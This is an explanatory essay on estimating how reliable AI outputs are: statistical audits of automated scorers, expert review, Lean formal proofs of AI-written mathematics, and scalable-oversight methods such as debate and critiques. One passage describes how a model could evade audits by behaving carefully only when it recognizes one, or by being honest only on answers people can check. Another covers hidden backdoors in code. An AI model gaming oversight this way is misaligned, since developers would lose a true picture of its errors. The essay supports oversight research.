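Developers usually have the scorer's verdict on every answer as well as expert verdicts on a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two without assuming anything about how good the scorer is. To estimate what share of the answers are acceptable, they start with the scorer's pass rate and subtract however much the scorer was too generous in the audit:

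estimate = scorer's pass rate on everything − (scorer's pass rate in the audit − experts' pass rate in the audit)

Suppose a scorer passes 92 percent of 10,000 answers. On a random 200 of these, it also passes 92 percent, but experts pass 80 percent. The corrected estimate is 92 − (92 − 80) = 80 percent.

That estimate is the same as the experts' pass rate, because the scorer passed the same share of answers in the audit as overall. If it had passed 95 percent of the audited answers, the sample would probably have been a little better than average, and the estimate would be 92 − (95 − 80) = 77 percent.

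The scorer's verdicts can also narrow the margin of error. Count each audited answer as +1 if the scorer passes it and the experts don't, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if they agree. The 95 percent margin is then

1.96 × √(variance of these differences / 200 + variance of the scorer's verdicts / 10,000)

The result depends on what kind of mistakes the scorer makes:

| Method | Disagreements in the audit | Estimate | Margin |
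|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' 200 verdicts alone | – | 80% | ±5.5 points |
| Corrected scorer, errors in one direction | 24 bad answers passed | 80% | ±4.5 points |
| Corrected scorer, errors in both directions | 30 bad answers passed, 6 good ones failed | 80% | ±5.7 points |

In the second row, the 200 audits with the scorer give about the same error margin as 300 without it. In the third row, using the scorer makes the margin slightly wider than using the audits alone, but doesn't bias the estimate. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) compared the method with an earlier one and found that the newer method's error margins were valid, while the earlier method needed very strong assumptions, such as the prediction model being exactly right.

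The 80 percent is an estimate for the whole group. About 2,000 of the 10,000 answers are unacceptable and the scorer rejected only 800, so at least about 1,200 bad answers got through, but the estimate doesn't identify them. The developers with the million-line program have to decide about one answer, and an audit of 200 other programs helps them only to the extent that their program is like those 200.

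### When the sample misleads

Both calculations assume that the audited answers are representative of the rest. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 answers concern long programs that the experts can't judge, so they draw all 200 audited answers from the other 7,000. The scorer passes 92 percent of both kinds, and the experts pass 90 percent of the audited short programs. The corrected estimate is 90 percent, with a margin of about 2 points if the scorer and experts disagree on as few answers as their pass rates allow. If only half of the long programs are acceptable, the true figure is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 percent, far outside the margin. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to certain kinds of distribution shift, but no formula can correct for a kind of program that never appears in the audit.

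A model could cause the same problem deliberately by answering carefully whenever it recognized an audit. Developers can defend well against the simplest version of this by collecting all of the answers before drawing the sample, so that the model can no longer change them. But this only hides which of the checkable answers the experts will pick. If the model can tell that nobody is able to check long programs, it can be honest only about the short ones.

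A few very expensive checks of long programs are therefore more valuable than hundreds of extra checks of short ones. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike accepts that people might be able to do such checks in rare cases. If experts could settle 30 randomly chosen long programs and found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate for long programs would fall from 100 percent to about 10. The limit for the whole set would fall from 31 percent to about 4, though with somewhat less than 95 percent confidence, because two separate limits would have to hold. Those 30 checks would be a better use of money than the other 300, even if they cost more in total.

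### Expert panels

The calculations treat expert verdicts as the truth. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made an unusual effort to get good ones. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model usage per paper, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

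The researchers who reviewed the two papers rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they had chosen data and experiments poorly and drawn conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they could probably spot faults that ordinary reviewers would miss. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers also knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

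Reviews this thorough take days, so there were only two. Even if the two papers had been a random sample of what such agents produce, two rejections out of two would be compatible with an acceptance rate of up to 78 percent, so the detailed criticisms are better evidence than the number of rejections.

Ordinary peer review is cheaper, but its decisions are much less consistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. NeurIPS also doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line. If developers audited their scorer using reviewers' decisions as labels, prediction-powered inference would estimate how often reviewers approve of the answers rather than how often the answers are right.

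A rejected paper can also contain true results, so judging a paper's quality isn't quite the same as judging whether its claims are true. For a factual claim, it may be better to have another team repeat the experiment. But that can take as many resources as the original work, and it wouldn't have exposed the main fault in the agents' papers, because a result can be repeatable and still not support the conclusion.

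### Answers that arrive later

Some answers can be checked later, once the outcome is known. An election result shows whether a forecast was right, and a laboratory can make a new material to test a model's prediction of how it will behave. Suppose a scorer gives each of 1,000 programs a 0.97 probability of being safe, and 100 of them turn out to have serious faults over the following year. At most 90 percent were safe, so the scorer was overconfident, and people can discover this without understanding the programs.

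However, a program that has caused no trouble after a year may still have a backdoor that nobody has used yet. Developers also see outcomes only for the programs they run, so they rarely learn whether the ones they rejected were safe. And by the time the results arrive, developers may have replaced the scorer with a newer model that makes different mistakes.

Waiting for expert review tests a developer's confidence in its own model's answers. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians who had already solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts found a mistake in one attempt that OpenAI had been confident about. It also reports that, after hearing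 from experts, OpenAI considered at least five of the attempts likely to be correct. Several others were still under review, even though the problems had known solutions.

### What a formal proof settles

Mathematicians can also check an answer by writing the statement and its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. If the proof passes, the statement follows from the axioms, however long the proof is, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it.

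People still have to make sure that the Lean statement is the one they care about. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages, and the Lean version to around a million lines of code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how five physicists, convened by OpenAI, checked that the Lean statement and the definitions behind it matched the problem as physicists understand it. They declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, though they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They didn't need to, because Lean had checked the steps.

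A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They asked a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate a proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The user's written proof incorrectly factored the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. The theorem is therefore true, but the user's proof is still wrong.

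Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m using derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it proves something weaker. Another bound differs in both its statement and its proof. They claim that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

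The paper also proves that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result about resolving ambiguity in arbitrary text, so people can still compare a particular lemma with a particular piece of code, as the researchers did.

#### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written largely by a model it hadn't released, on 372 groups of mathematical results. About 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers had to rely on written proofs, and OpenAI warned that some could contain errors.

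OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's later article credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit.

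The three withdrawals out of 722 (0.4 percent) don't give an error rate, because people had barely started reading. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most worried about the ones without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who works on formal proof, went through 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified.

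A random audit would be more informative. If experts checked 60 randomly chosen manuscripts without Lean proofs and found fatal errors in three, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 12 percent of all such manuscripts had fatal errors. That estimate would apply only to the manuscripts OpenAI published. The company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland argues that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

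How quickly experts settle whether a result is correct seems to depend on how much attention it gets and how readable it is. In late November, experts had still not verified the October release's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim as unsure whether anyone understood the proof even then. The same article says that an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to obtain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which researchers verified within about a week of its announcement.

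When a result has a Lean proof, people can know it is true long before they know why. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives the example of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important claim about which problems are hard for computers to solve even approximately. The proof in OpenAI's release came with a Lean certificate, but Aaronson wrote the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs.

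A formal proof about the million-line program would be just as reliable, but only for properties that the developers can state. For example, they could state that nobody can log in without an entry in the list of users. A proof of this would rule out a secret password, but not a hidden routine that sends customer records to an outside server. To prove that the program has no backdoors at all, someone would first have to define every kind of backdoor.

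### Helping people judge

Most questions have no formal version, so people have to judge the answers, and they may need AI help to do it. Researchers test such help with "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get the right answers with the model's help, without seeing the experts' answers. The researchers then compare the two sets of answers to measure how well the help works.

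Bowman and colleagues reported the first experiments of this kind in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They let people chat with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions and questions about long texts they had little time to read. People did substantially better with the model than they had alone, and better than the model did alone. That is encouraging for such a simple method, but the model was not trying to mislead them.

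#### Debate

Debate is designed for the case where a model might mislead people. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, each pointing out the other's mistakes, and a weaker judge decides. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using debaters who had read a story that the judges hadn't. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of weaker language models acting as judges from 48 to 76 percent, and that of human judges from 60 to 88 percent. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasive debaters find it easier to defend the truth.

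These conditions favoured debate because the debaters could quote the story, and a tool confirmed for the judge that the quotations were real. A single quotation is often enough to refute a false claim about a story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) reports mixed results for debate, compared with letting the judge answer alone, on tasks where judges could see everything the debaters could. Debate did consistently beat a single adviser who had to argue for an answer chosen at random.

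A judge's existing beliefs also affect how much debate helps. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge disputed factual claims, such as claims about COVID-19. They were about 10 percentage points more accurate after reading a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs but only about 5 for sceptics, who were more often wrong to begin with. Security reviewers who are sure that a certain pattern of code is harmless may be similarly hard to persuade.

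The outlook is worse when the judge is much weaker than the debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues had models of different strengths play games in which one tries to oversee another, then used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a much stronger model. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the stronger of two chess players would score about 91 percent, they estimated a success rate of 51.7 percent for debate and 10.0 percent for a game in which the overseer has to find a backdoor in code. Both estimates assume the best possible chain of intermediate overseers. They are extrapolated from simple games, so the exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight, but the large difference between the two games is a bad sign for using debate on the million-line program.

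A debater can also hide a mistake in a very large argument. Suppose it claims that a program is safe because each of its 1,000 modules is safe, but one of those 1,000 claims is false. Its opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the false claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes having the opponent give a probability for each claim instead of finding the false one. The researchers prove that honest debaters can then win without much more computing power than their opponents, provided the conclusion isn't too sensitive to small changes in those probabilities. A backdoor might violate that condition, since one bad module out of 1,000 can make the whole program unsafe.

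#### Critiques

One model can critique another's work by looking for faults, and people then decide whether the faults are real. This works best when the critic points to a specific place. Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they were concerned about one lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper and asked it to find any mismatches with the Lean code. After about three minutes, it pointed out that the lemma uses m + 4 and the Lean theorem uses m + 5, and it gave the page and the lines of code. The researchers could confirm this by reading two short passages, whereas finding the right lines themselves could have taken far longer.

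A critic's overall verdict is much harder to use. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about the October manuscripts, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". The older model might have been right, or it might have failed to follow a stronger model's work, and asking it was not enough to tell which.

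Critics also invent faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also described bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. An invented fault wastes a few minutes in a short program, but in the million-line program the developers could spend days on each one and start to ignore the critic.

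The study of AI-written research shows a different weakness. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats but continued with the same unpromising approach. Accurate criticism helps people who read it and can reject the work, but it may not help much if only the model that produced the work reads it.

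#### Better labels for the scorer

Leike would use these methods to produce better labels for the scorer. People would judge debates, or compare responses with the help of AI critiques. He gives some evidence that judging work is easier than doing it. In experiments with InstructGPT, the gap between the answers labellers could write and the answers they could judge was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute by a factor of about 100 to 1,000.

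Assistance could also reduce the number of answers nobody can check. Suppose it let experts check half of the 30 percent they previously could not, and an audit of 300 answers from the enlarged checkable set again found no errors. The guaranteed upper limit on the error rate would then fall from about 31 percent to about 16 percent. This limit holds only if the experts' assisted verdicts are right. Sandwiching experiments can measure how often assisted verdicts are right, but only on questions that someone could already answer without the assistance.
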